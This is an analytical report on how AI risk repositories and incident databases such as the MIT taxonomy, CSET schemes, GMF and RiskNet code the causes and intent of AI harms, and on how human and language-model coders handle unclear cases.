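|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 38 | 45% | 45% | 32% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 18 | 28% | 50% | 28% |
| Lack of transparency | 40 | 28% | 45% | 20% |
| Governance failure | 56 | 25% | 43% | 18% |
| Inequality and job quality | 44 | 16% | 48% | 14% |
| Multi-agent risks | 46 | 24% | 26% | 13% |
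| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 68 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 19 | 21% | 16% | 5% |
| False or misleading information | 41 | 7% | 20% | 0% |
| **All coded risks** | **1,390** | **20%** | **31%** | **at least 11%** |

Loss of human agency has the highest share of risks coded "Other". The subdomain covers both people handing important decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce people's control, so its definition includes a human cause and an AI cause. A document that describes both in one sentence will get "Other". Some of the warnings also involve many contributors. If enough organisations automate their decisions in ways that are hard to understand or challenge, people may come to feel helpless, although no single organisation caused this.

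In the 2024 version, 7 of the 22 risks under loss of human agency were double residuals, which is also 32%. Of the 16 risks added by 2025, 5 were double residuals, or 31%. The pattern therefore does not come from one or two unusual documents in the first batch.

The subdomain on pollution of the information ecosystem covers AI-generated misinformation tailored so closely to each reader that people no longer share a picture of reality. Five of its 18 risks are double residuals, and those five are the only ones in the subdomain with no clear entity. None of the 41 risks about false or misleading information is a double residual, and 90% of them have the entity code "AI". Millions of false chatbot answers might contribute to the gradual loss of a shared reality, so that loss often lacks the obvious source that a single false answer has.

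These two subdomains have high percentages of double residuals, but together they contain only 17 of the roughly 150 in the repository. The subdomain on AI systems that pursue their own goals is much larger, so its 16% share amounts to about 15 risks, more than loss of human agency has. Most double residuals are scattered across topics where they are a minority of the risks.

Three-quarters of the 68 risks about fraud, scams and targeted manipulation are coded "Human" and "Intentional", but 6 are coded "Other" on both fields. Fraud requires someone who means to deceive, so these 6 are unlikely to be cases with no actor. More likely, the source named the danger without describing who would carry it out, or the description was broad enough to include other things.

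The topic of a risk can also be a misleading guide to its cause. Under governance failure, several frameworks list the difficulty of establishing who is liable when an AI system goes wrong. Under lack of transparency, some list a "responsibility gap" that arises because nobody can check whether a system complied with the rules. These risks concern missing responsibility, but their causes may be clear. For example, "Companies conceal how their models work, so victims cannot prove fault" has a human cause and probably an intentional one. The double residuals in these subdomains are therefore not necessarily the risks for which nobody would be responsible.

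### Races, crowds of machines and lost jobs

An arms race is a standard example of a harm that no participant chooses. Each company or state speeds up because the others might, and all of them end up with less safety than they wanted. Even so, coders did not put most such warnings under "Other". Of the 19 risks about competitive dynamics, they coded 8 (42%) as "Human" and "Intentional", and only 1 (5%) is a double residual.

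This follows from the coding rules and the way frameworks describe a race. They tend to describe what its participants do, such as cutting corners on safety, releasing systems too early, or favouring profit over the public's long-term interests. Because these descriptions have human subjects with goals, a coder who follows the wording will enter "Human". The coder will often enter "Intentional" as well, because a rushed release is an expected result of trying to get ahead. The rules don't require the coder to consider whether the race would have continued if that company had withdrawn.

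Three more of the 19 risks have no clear entity but are coded "Unintentional", perhaps the closest match to the usual idea of a race that nobody wanted. They are not double residuals, because the coders could code their intent.

Multi-agent risks provide a similar test, with AI systems in place of companies. They arise when AI systems interact, even if each is safe by itself. Slattery and colleagues cite an experiment from Hammond and colleagues (2025) in which driving models had learned either American or Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles. All the models had the goal of clearing a path, but together they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. The mismatch between customs, rather than bad driving by any one model, would have delayed an ambulance behind them.

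Yet 70% of multi-agent risks have the entity code "AI", and 24% are "Other". As with the race, the contributors were all of one type, so the coders could enter that type. If the coders had put every warning about interacting AI systems under "Other", those 46 risks would have raised the repository's share of "Other" codes from 20% to more than 22%.

Of the 44 risks about inequality and job quality, 37 have a definite entity, usually "Human". Intent is "Other" for 21 of the 44 and "Unintentional" for only 5. The most common combination is "Human" and "Intentional", with 13 risks. The frameworks tend to describe automation as something that employers or developers do, often knowingly. A framework that describes a gap like the one in the payroll data as "companies replace workers with AI" gives it a clear human cause, even though no single employer explains the gap.

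Slattery and colleagues offer two explanations for why codes vary widely within some subdomains, such as privacy, overreliance, loss of human agency and governance failure. Researchers may disagree about the causes of these risks, or the risks may be more complex than others. This variation between records is different from an "Other" code on a single record. If one document attributes overreliance to users and another attributes it to chatbots, the subdomain will contain one "Human" and one "AI" but no "Other". If a third document attributes it to both in the same sentence, that record will be coded "Other".

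### Small numbers and single coders

Some of the most striking percentages depend on very few risks. Each risk about competitive dynamics accounts for about 5 percentage points, so a second double residual would have raised the share from 5% to 11%, the repository average. Coding one risk about pollution of the information ecosystem differently would have changed that subdomain's share from 28% to 22% or 33%. The subdomain on AI welfare and rights has only three coded risks, so its percentages are best ignored.

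The records are also not independent of each other. The repository includes three frameworks from 2021, 2022 and 2023 with the same lead author, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, and the MIT team describes some of their risks as near-identical. If one of these risks has an unclear cause, much the same wording can produce three residual codes. The researchers who wrote later frameworks had also read the earlier ones. Standard margins of error treat each record as a separate observation, so they would make the percentages look more precise than they are.

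The coding itself is more uncertain. Only one person coded each risk, so there is no measure of inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent coders give the same record the same code. Slattery and colleagues say they have not done a formal validation study, and they recommend one with coders from outside the team.

The article reports two high agreement rates, but both are from an earlier stage, when reviewers chose which documents to include in the repository. That is a different task from deciding whether a sentence attributes a risk to a human, an AI system or neither. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 articles (91%) in a practice round of screening, and on all of the full texts that both of them checked.

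A second coder might disagree about many individual risks but hardly change the overall percentage. If this coder reread all 1,390 risks from 2025, gave a definite entity to a quarter of the roughly 278 coded "Other", and moved 5% of the remaining 1,112 into "Other", about 70 risks would leave the category and 56 would enter it. The share coded "Other" would fall only from 20% to 19%. The effect on a subdomain could be much larger. If 4 of the 12 double residuals under loss of human agency were among the risks that left, and none replaced them, double residuals would drop from 32% to 21% of that subdomain, close to the figure for lack of transparency.

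## How human annotators code intent and cause in incidents

The MIT coders often had only a sentence or two to judge a risk from. People who code incidents have news articles and sometimes a court case, so they should be able to settle more questions about cause. Several groups have coded records from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by hand. They left more or fewer causes open depending on their sources and on what their scheme let them enter when they were unsure.

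### What counts as an accident

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, created its first incident taxonomy in 2021 and applied it to 100 AIID incidents. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. A random selection then went through a final quality check.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines the values for one field, "probable level of intent". Annotators chose "Accident" if the harm had certainly or very probably come from the system acting unexpectedly. They chose "Deliberate or expected" if the system had certainly or very probably acted more or less as at least one party responsible for it expected. They chose "Unclear" if the evidence was too thin or contradictory to support either. They coded 72 incidents as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as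 unclear.

The code "accident" refers to a gap between what the system did and what people expected. It does not imply that nobody was to blame. If a driverless car fails to recognise a cyclist and crashes, the crash is an accident whether the company tested the car carefully or ignored its own engineers' warnings.

"Deliberate or expected" is just as easy to misread because, like MIT's "Intentional", it can apply even when nobody wanted the harm. In the traffic-jam version of the ambulance story, all three navigation apps worked as their makers expected, so an annotator following the definition would probably choose "Deliberate or expected" for a death that no one intended. The four incidents with that code were therefore not necessarily malicious.

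Under the definition, a case also counts as "Deliberate or expected" if the system's behaviour surprised its developer but not the company using it, because one responsible party expected it. The MIT coders would put such a case under "Other". CSET's 24% therefore reflects poor evidence alone more closely than MIT's 30% for intent does.

Annotators also record up to three parties responsible for the AI system, meaning those with operational control over it or over the people who ran it. Google has 19 incidents, Amazon 7, Tesla 5, and Facebook and Apple 4 each. The page appears to list only the five most common values, so if annotators entered "unknown" at all, they did so for at most 4 incidents, though they may have left the field blank for others. News articles usually name the company behind a system, but that company's decision may not explain the harm, and the field has no place for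 a regulator or bystander whose choices also mattered.

Intent was not the question that gave the annotators the most trouble.

| Field in the 2021 taxonomy | Incidents coded unclear or unknown, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Whether harm occurred or was only a near miss | 44 |
| Intent | 24 |
| Type of failure within the AI system | 22 |
| Severity of the harm | 16 |
| How independently the system operated | 10 |

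For 44 incidents, the annotators could not tell whether the system had caused harm or only come close to causing it. They coded all but 28 incidents as accidents, so they must have coded at least 16 of those 44 as accidents though the harm was in doubt.

### A stricter test for AI harm

CSET's next scheme, the AI Harm Taxonomy, defines harm more strictly. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an entity, a harm that the entity experienced or could reasonably have experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. If any element is missing, the incident can stay in the AIID, but CSET does not count it as an AI harm.

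Annotators answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether the AI's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the test with two crashes. In Delhi in 2017, a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI's behaviour did not cause the crash, so this was not an AI harm. The other crash, in Arizona in 2018, did count as one. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a pedestrian. Its model was bad at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians and noticed the danger too late.

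AI need not be the only cause of a harm, but Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or behaved differently. The field definition on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page is looser because it allows a "yes" if the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently. An annotator who thinks better software might have prevented a death could answer "yes" under the field definition but only "maybe" under their framework.

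The traffic jam fits either version as poorly as it fit the AIID's own entry test, because the answer for each navigation app taken alone is "no". "Maybe" would also be wrong, because it means that the link is unclear, and here the inquiry has established all the facts.

The test for a harmed entity excludes other diffuse harms. For tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, someone must in principle be able to identify the specific person or thing affected, even if no article does so. A group that annotators can describe only in general terms does not meet this test, though it is enough for the intangible harms that CSET tracked, which include discrimination. For example, Google's advertising system showed ads for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names that suggested the person was Black.

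Suppose, as before, that AI caused the whole gap in young people's employment. CSET's definition of financial loss includes being unable to get something monetary, so a job that a graduate never got could count. But nobody can identify those graduates, so the harm fails the test for tangible harm. It probably wouldn't count as discrimination either, because CSET's guidance follows US federal law, which protects only people over 40 from age discrimination. An annotator would reject the case as an AI harm before considering anyone's intent, so it would not be included in a count of unclear causes.

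The definition seems to exclude about a third of the coded incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page has 268 entries for the sector where an incident occurred, and 174 of them belong to incidents that meet the definition. The share is approximate because some incidents have more than one sector. Only one of the 268 entries is "unclear", since an article about a hospital's software, for example, leaves little doubt about the sector.

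The AI Harm Taxonomy also has a narrower question about intent. Annotators record whether someone developed or deployed the AI to perform the harm and, if so, whether the reported harm was the one intended. They would now answer "no" for the navigation apps, whose behaviour counted as "expected" under the 2021 definition. The charts cover only selected fields and leave out intent, so they provide no newer figure to compare with the 24%.

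By the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 214 incidents had been coded with this taxonomy. CSET later said that it had applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work. Those incidents make up about a fifth of the database as of around May 2026.

### When annotators disagree

CSET's annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club that used an AI camera to follow the ball during its broadcasts. In a match in October 2020, the camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the game. Some people would call this a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, which would make it a harm.

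CSET tried to reduce such disagreements by revising its definitions and adding examples. It also had annotators answer factual questions first, such as whether the incident happened during a test. According to *Lessons for Editors*, these steps helped but did not eliminate the disagreements, partly because annotators brought their own cultural and personal experience to each case.

Neither publication gives an agreement rate, so a reader cannot tell how often two annotators coded the same record differently. The AIID has separate pages for individual annotators, including *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, and someone with the underlying codes might be able to calculate a rate.

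Better training would not remove every disagreement about cause. The direct-link test depends on what would have happened if the system had behaved differently, and *Lessons for Editors* warns that the answer may be unattainable. Even the system's developer may not know, for instance if the logs were incomplete or destroyed. Two careful annotators can then reach different answers without either making a mistake. If they settle on one answer for publication, the record does not show that they disagreed.

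### Known and potential causes

Pittaras and McGregor propose the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. It has labels for what a system was meant to do, how it worked and what went wrong technically. Annotators can attach as many labels as they need. They mark each one "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does, and add a passage from the source and an explanation.

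Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the method with a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them". The system's goal, translation, is obvious from the news report, which also mentions neural networks but does not establish why the translation failed. An annotator therefore looks at earlier translation incidents and draws on expert knowledge, which here suggests limited or unbalanced training data.

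In an early trial on about 12% of the database, the labels split roughly evenly between known and potential. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows that annotators are mainly unsure about failures and methods. Autonomous driving is the known goal of 37 incidents, while no listed potential goal has more than one. Among technical failures, "Distributional Bias" (roughly, a skew in the data) is known in 39 incidents and potential in 25, so nearly two in five of those labels are informed guesses.

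An annotator who suspects two causes can record both as potential, which gives a later investigator something to check. If "unclear" were the only option, those suspicions would go unrecorded. Pittaras and McGregor also treat disagreement between annotators as useful information, because the incidents they disagree about are likely to have opaque causes.

GMF covers only technical failures, however, and has no field for who acted or what they intended. *Lessons for Editors* points out that many deepfakes and many societal harms involve no technical failure. The software that cloned the dispatcher's voice in the ambulance story worked correctly, so an annotator could record its goal and method but would have no failure to enter.

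### Design, misuse and doubtful intent

A later CSET report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), identified six ways AI leads to harm and tested these categories on a random sample of 200 AIID incidents. The three intentional mechanisms are systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system has harmful side effects where it is deployed. An incident can involve more than one mechanism. AI failures were the most common, with 89 incidents.

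Hoffmann's coding scheme has no "unclear" category for intent. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and that outsiders rarely know enough about a company's decisions to place a case on it. When it was unclear whether a harm was deliberate or a side effect, Hoffmann assumed it was unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. Applying the same assumption to all 24 of CSET's "Unclear" incidents in 2021 would have emptied that category without adding any information about the incidents.

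The two schemes can also lead to opposite codes for the same incident. Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to the expected number of customers, which left workers with short notice and widely varying hours. Hoffmann classifies this as integration harm, and therefore as unintentional, because Starbucks probably did not set out to cause hardship. Under the 2021 definition, the incident would be "Deliberate or expected", because the software did what Starbucks expected of it.

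In 48 of the 200 incidents (24%), someone evidently meant to cause harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built the system for that purpose or a user had misused an ordinary one. A fake nude image, for example, might come from an app made for such images or from a general image generator, and news reports seldom identify the model. The 2021 taxonomy's figure for unclear intent is also 24%, but this is a coincidence.

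Many cases that the MIT entity field would put under "Other" fit a more definite category, failures of human oversight. In one example, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests that immigrants took for UK visas. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government then cancelled thousands of visas. The category captures the contributions of both the software and the reviewers.

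Hoffmann's examples of integration harm usually have a responsible actor. After Chicago's police adopted a gunshot detection system, the system sent officers out about 70 times a day, and they reached emergency callers more slowly. The delays didn't require a malfunction, but the police department had chosen to use the system. Hoffmann leaves out harms that rarely appear as separate incidents, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

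### Who is responsible for generative AI incidents

Generative AI incidents include many deepfakes and scams. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. They recorded who was harmed, the kind of harm, and every "failure mode" that contributed. They had no separate field for the responsible party, so they had no residual category for it either.

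Some of the 14 failure modes imply an actor. The most common, malicious use, requires a person who uses AI to harm others and applies to 198 incidents, or 40%. In CSET's 2021 taxonomy, only 4% of incidents were deliberate or expected. The difference does not necessarily mean that malice became more common, because Li and colleagues studied only generative AI and defined malicious use by what a person was trying to do, not by whether a system behaved as expected.

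Their nearest equivalent to a residual category is "contested use", with 7 incidents (1.4%). It covers cases in which it was unclear whether anyone had used generative AI, such as false accusations of dishonesty. It does not cover uncertainty about who was responsible for a harm.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they often could not infer from the reports whether a failure had caused a harm, but they had no code for such cases, so the low figure doesn't mean that the other causes were certain. Two of them coded most of the incidents independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus, but they did not report how often they had disagreed. If they could not tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed that it had. For example, a chatbot reportedly persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

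Their scheme can record several causes for one incident. When people submitted false information from a chatbot to a court, for example, the chatbot had invented it and the user had failed to check it. Li and colleagues coded both failures and considered both necessary for the harm. But the counts for the 14 failure modes add up to only 557 across 499 incidents. If every incident has at least one failure mode, at most 58 have more than one, so at least 88% have a single recorded cause. Most of these incidents may have had one main failure, or the news reports may have focused on one.

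Researchers still classify causes by when a failure arose. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, groups failure modes by stage of the AI system's life cycle. A failure during development suggests that the developer caused it, but does not show which decision led to it or that anyone expected harm.

### The flash crash of 2010

Annotators have coded the 2010 stock market "flash crash" under both CSET's 2021 taxonomy and GMF, and people still disagree about its cause. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered much of the loss. About $1 trillion in share value was temporarily lost.

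The two main US market regulators published a joint account later that year. It begins with Waddell & Reed, a fund manager that used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

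Market-makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, then made matters worse. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*, regulators found that some offered less attractive prices and others withdrew completely. Some switched to manual trading and could not keep up. By then, high-frequency traders were selling more than they bought, but so were most other participants.

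This account has a first event but no obvious culprit. Waddell & Reed's sale was legal, and a market-maker that stops buying during a crash is protecting itself. Fortune's *Why we still can't prevent flash crashes* (2011) argued that modern electronic markets "were not designed — they just happened". On that view, the crash comes close to having an absent actor.

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader facing 22 US charges. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply and demand. In 2009, he had asked someone to help him build a program for this. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. Neither offence required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the 2010 flash crash.

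His share of the blame remains disputed. One article in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 28* describes him as the trader who caused the crash, and another says his manipulation contributed to it. In a third, investors ask how such a small trader could have moved the whole market. The charges also covered other days, when no comparable crash followed, so his spoofing was not enough on its own to cause one. It could still have been necessary if his fake orders had weakened the market before Waddell & Reed began to sell.

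Annotators had to fit these competing accounts into a few fields.

| Field | Entry for the flash crash |
|---|---|
| AIID: alleged developers and deployers | Sarao, Waddell & Reed, Barclays Capital |
| CSET 2021: supplier of the technology | Sarao |
| CSET 2021: intent | Deliberate or expected |
| GMF: known goal | Automatic stock trading |
| GMF: potential technical failures | Overfitting, gaming vulnerability |

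The intent code fits both Sarao, whose program did what he wanted, and Waddell & Reed, whose program sold as instructed. A reader therefore cannot use the code to tell whether the crash came mainly from a fraud or from a legal sale. The code also does not mean that anyone intended a crash. The AI Harm Taxonomy could record that Sarao built his program to do harm but that a different harm followed. However, that taxonomy excludes rule-based software, so some of the trading programs might not count as AI.

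GMF's annotators were more cautious. They marked both technical failures as potential, and the label "gaming vulnerability" at least allows that Sarao's fake orders may have misled other traders' software.

Short summaries tend to replace the many contributors with one. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the AIID, attributes the crash to "a trading algorithm". A later entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI-Driven Trading Linked to Market Crashes and Volatility on Wall Street* (2023), attributes it to AI trading systems in general. The regulators said that market-makers who stopped buying played a large part in the collapse, but none of the coded fields include them. The fields can record who supplied or ran a system, but not who withdrew from the market.

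The evidence about the flash crash is contradictory, and annotators could code incidents with contradictory evidence as "unclear". CSET coded 24 incidents that way, but the flash crash is apparently one of the 4 it coded as deliberate or expected.

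## What machine classifiers do with unclear cases

CSET's annotators took two years to code nearly 300 incidents. A language model can code the whole AI Incident Database (AIID) and recode it whenever the categories change. In the best-known project of this kind, which uses MIT's Causal Taxonomy, the model assigned the entity code "Other" to fewer than 1% of incidents, while MIT's coders assigned it to 21% of risk records.

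### How the MIT tracker codes an incident

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is a public website that sorts AIID incidents by cause, topic and severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the original tool worked. For each incident, it sent the news reports to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, which summarised the incident, listed the reported harms and assigned codes for topic, entity, intent and timing. A second request, for severity ratings, included only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had contributed to mistakes. The causal codes came from the first request, so commentary in the articles about who was to blame could still influence them.

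The model usually has more text to work with than the MIT coders, who often had only a sentence. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in the AIID in March 2026, or about four per incident.

The tool also stores a short justification for every code and a confidence rating reflecting whether the reports contained enough information. According to the June 2025 release notes of the AI Incident Tracker (2025), a new version began recording ambiguities, alternative interpretations and a diagram of several potential causes for each incident.

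These extra fields let the model record uncertainty outside the codes themselves. In the ambulance story, a newspaper blamed "a problem with the dispatch system" without explaining it. The tool could code that incident "AI" and "Unintentional" with a low confidence rating, and a chart of the entity codes would then count it as an ordinary AI failure. A person with only the three values would need to use "Other" to express the same doubt.

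### Very few incidents under "Other"

The AI Incident Database lists the tracker's codes for 988 incidents.

| Field | Most common value | Second value | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 (71%) | Human: 281 (28%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 (57%) | Intentional: 416 (42%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| Timing | After deployment: 958 (97%) | Before deployment: 22 (2%) | 8 (0.8%) |

The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and a company called Arcola AI now runs the classification. The Initiative reports that about half of the incidents are now coded as intentional and 2% as occurring before deployment. It gives no shares for entity or for "Other", so the data on the earlier 988 incidents remain the best written source for those.

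The AIID requires a specific event, and reports of an event usually mention somebody or something that acted. This explains part of the difference from the risk records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* warns of a similar limit in the tracker's severity scale, which rates individual incidents and so misses harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement.

The database's entry rules cannot explain why the model's results differ from those of CSET's annotators, because both coded incidents from the same database. The annotators coded intent as "Unclear" for 24 out of 100 incidents. If the 988 incidents include all of CSET's, at most 12 of those 24 can be "Other" in the tracker, so the model must have given at least 12 a definite intent.

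Some of those definite codes may be justified. CSET asked whether the system had behaved as expected, a slightly different question from MIT's, and later articles may have settled some cases. The model may also have given the most likely answer where a person would have declined to choose. Someone could check by comparing the two sets of codes incident by incident and reading the justifications the tool stored.

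An incident's code can also change when the classification tool changes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* put the intentional share at 51%, up from 42% among the 988 incidents. By then the tracker held about 1,220 incidents, judging by the overview's other figures. For the older codes to have stayed the same, nearly 90% of the added incidents (roughly 205 of 230) would have to be intentional, but the number classified under malicious actors rose by 143. The June 2025 version reclassified the entire dataset, so some older incidents probably switched from "Unintentional" to "Intentional" without any new facts.

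### Testing the tracker against people

In an early spot-check, Mylius found that the tool's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in around 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful pilot. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately coded 10 incidents, using only the incident reports and the model's instructions. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set of codes, which the team compared with the codes from eight language models.

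The models did best on the causal codes. There were 30, three per incident, and all eight models matched the consensus more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. The tracker's site says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

That comparison favours the models. If, for example, the two reviewers agreed on 21 of the 30 codes and settled the other 9 by adopting the first reviewer's answer 5 times and the second's 4 times, the first reviewer would match the consensus on 26 codes and the second on 25. Both would beat the baseline of 21 without having coded any better. A fairer test would compare each model with one reviewer at a time.

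The pilot also measured causal agreement as a percentage, without correcting for chance. A program that labelled every incident "AI", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment" would match 75% of the tracker's codes for the 988 incidents. The pilot deliberately included a wider mix of topics, so the program's match rate could be different there, but a high match rate on these fields is not hard to achieve.

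Ten incidents are also too few to test the use of "Other". It accounts for 28 of the 2,964 causal codes in the table, so a sample of 30 codes would include it 0.3 times on average. The published results don't show whether the reviewers or the models used it.

The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. A consistent model is easier to work with, but it may be repeating the same mistake, such as coding every unclear case as "AI".

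The MIT team plans to run a larger study and reclassify the whole database. It also suggests that future models could score how relevant each category is instead of choosing one, which would let them record both a human and an AI cause.

### A prompt that prefers doubt

Instructions can push a model towards leaving cases open. The software in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* classifies incidents by whether they match a precise question, such as one about injuries from driverless cars, rather than by cause. The model can answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and its instructions are to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt.

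By default, the model receives only the incident's title, a description and the names of the parties, so an "indeterminate" answer may mean that the missing fact was in an article the model never received. The software also enters "indeterminate" after three failed attempts to get an answer from the model, so this residual code can record a technical fault unrelated to the incident.

The researchers checked this software with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On whether an incident involving driverless cars matched the question overall, kappa averaged 0.69 between the model and the human raters and 0.56 among the humans. On whether the specified harm had occurred, it averaged 0.51 between the model and the humans and 0.80 among the humans. Only three people rated these incidents, so the averages are rough, but they show that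 a model can score well overall and poorly on a single field.

### RiskNet's eight types of cause

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a collection more than thirty times the size of the tracker. They started with about 683 million records, mostly news articles in English and Chinese. Keyword filters and a language model reduced these to about 777,000 reports of AI risks. The model classified 264,776 of the reports as describing a specific event, and additional software grouped those into 54,386 incidents.

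RiskNet uses MIT's three causal fields without the "Other" option. Each field then has two options, which makes eight causal types, and every incident gets exactly one. In the triage version of the ambulance story, a coder would have to leave out either the software or the dispatcher.

Many unclear cases never reach that stage. To count as an event, an article must identify a "grounded core actor", a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. RiskNet sets aside the other 512,000 or so reports as general discussion. An article about the traffic jam would probably be among them unless it singled out one of the app companies. Some of the excluded reports lacked a time or place rather than an actor, so the total does not measure how many harms were excluded for having no identifiable actor. The main actor in a news story is also not always the cause of the harm, so some cases with unclear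 causes still count as events.

A language model drafted labels for 2,285 incidents to test the codes, using summaries of five news reports for each. Two experts then reviewed each incident independently, and a third resolved disagreements. The experts' kappa was 0.74, which researchers usually consider substantial. Starting from the same machine-written draft may have brought their answers closer together, and forced choice can have the same effect. For example, two experts who think the software and the dispatcher both caused the delay may each enter "AI", and the kappa would count this as agreement about the cause.

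Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on most of these incidents and used it to code the full collection. On the held-out incidents, it matched the experts' codes for entity 80% of the time, for intent 78% and for timing 94%. If the same error rate holds across the collection, about 10,700 of the 54,386 incidents have an entity code the experts would reject.

There is also some doubt about whether "Other" was absent, because the usage notes mention incidents assigned to broad categories "such as *Other*". The test scores add to this doubt. For timing, the model's F1 score, which measures how well it finds the members of a category, was only 0.34. If a model is right 94% of the time, its F1 score averaged over two categories must be at least 0.48. The published score may cover only the rarer category, or the test data may have contained a third.

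### The same facts with and without "Other"

In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, an AI system's decision explains 45 and a human decision explains 25. A classifier forced to choose between the two would have to assign the remaining 30 to one of them, even though 12 involve both, 12 come from reports that do not give the cause, and in 6 nobody's decision explains the harm.

| What the coder does with the 30 unclear incidents | AI | Human | Other |
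|---|---|---|---|
| Uses "Other" | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Chooses "AI" when unsure | 75% | 25% | not allowed |
| Chooses "Human" when unsure | 45% | 55% | not allowed |
| Splits them evenly | 60% | 40% | not allowed |
| Leaves them out | 64% | 36% | not allowed |

The share of incidents attributed to AI systems is three-quarters in one row and less than half in another, although both rows cover the same incidents. Leaving out the unclear cases assumes that they would divide in the same way as the clear ones. Someone who sees only "AI 75%, Human 25%" cannot tell whether the coder found 75 clear AI failures or 45 clear ones and 30 doubtful ones.

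In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study people and language models that rate text, for example as toxic or not. They prove that when raters find both answers reasonable but may give only one, nobody can tell from the ratings how often that was the case, even if no rater makes a mistake. A "Maybe" option solves the problem if raters always use it when both answers are reasonable.

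Forced choice can also distort evaluations of a model. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, people and models sometimes favoured different answers when both were reasonable. The usual agreement scores then did not reliably identify the best model. In their case study of toxic comments, the standard method selected a model that performed up to 34% worse than the one their method selected.

Human and AI causes fit the same pattern, since both can be reasonable answers for one incident. MIT's "Other" category would work like "Maybe" if it meant only "both". But it also covers incidents where the actor is unstated or absent, so restoring it to RiskNet would show how many incidents were unclear but not why.

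### Flags and records outside the scheme

A coder can also choose a definite value and mark it as doubtful. Kumar and colleagues did this by hand in the Agent Incident Registry. They gave each of the 487 records one of four causal roles. The AI agent acted in 380 records and was the target in 69. In 36, a person acted on its output, and in 2, someone had only prompted it to respond. They also flagged 113 records whose role is debatable.

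The flag lets a reader calculate how much the debatable cases could change a result. The agent acted in 380 records (78%) as coded, and 315 of those are undisputed. If the agent acted in none of the 113 debatable cases, the share would be 65%, and if it acted in all of them, 88%. This calculation is not possible with RiskNet's single causal type.

Kumar and colleagues also match their records to the software security organisation OWASP's list of the ten main security risks for AI agents. They mark 36 records "out of scope", mostly perception and planning failures in systems without generative AI. This code means only that a list written for software agents does not apply to these failures, and their causes may still be clear.

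The registry also lists how the event began as "other" in 113 records and which tools the agent could use as "unknown" in all 487. The number of debatable cases is also 113, but this is a coincidence. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so Kumar and colleagues do not report an agreement rate.

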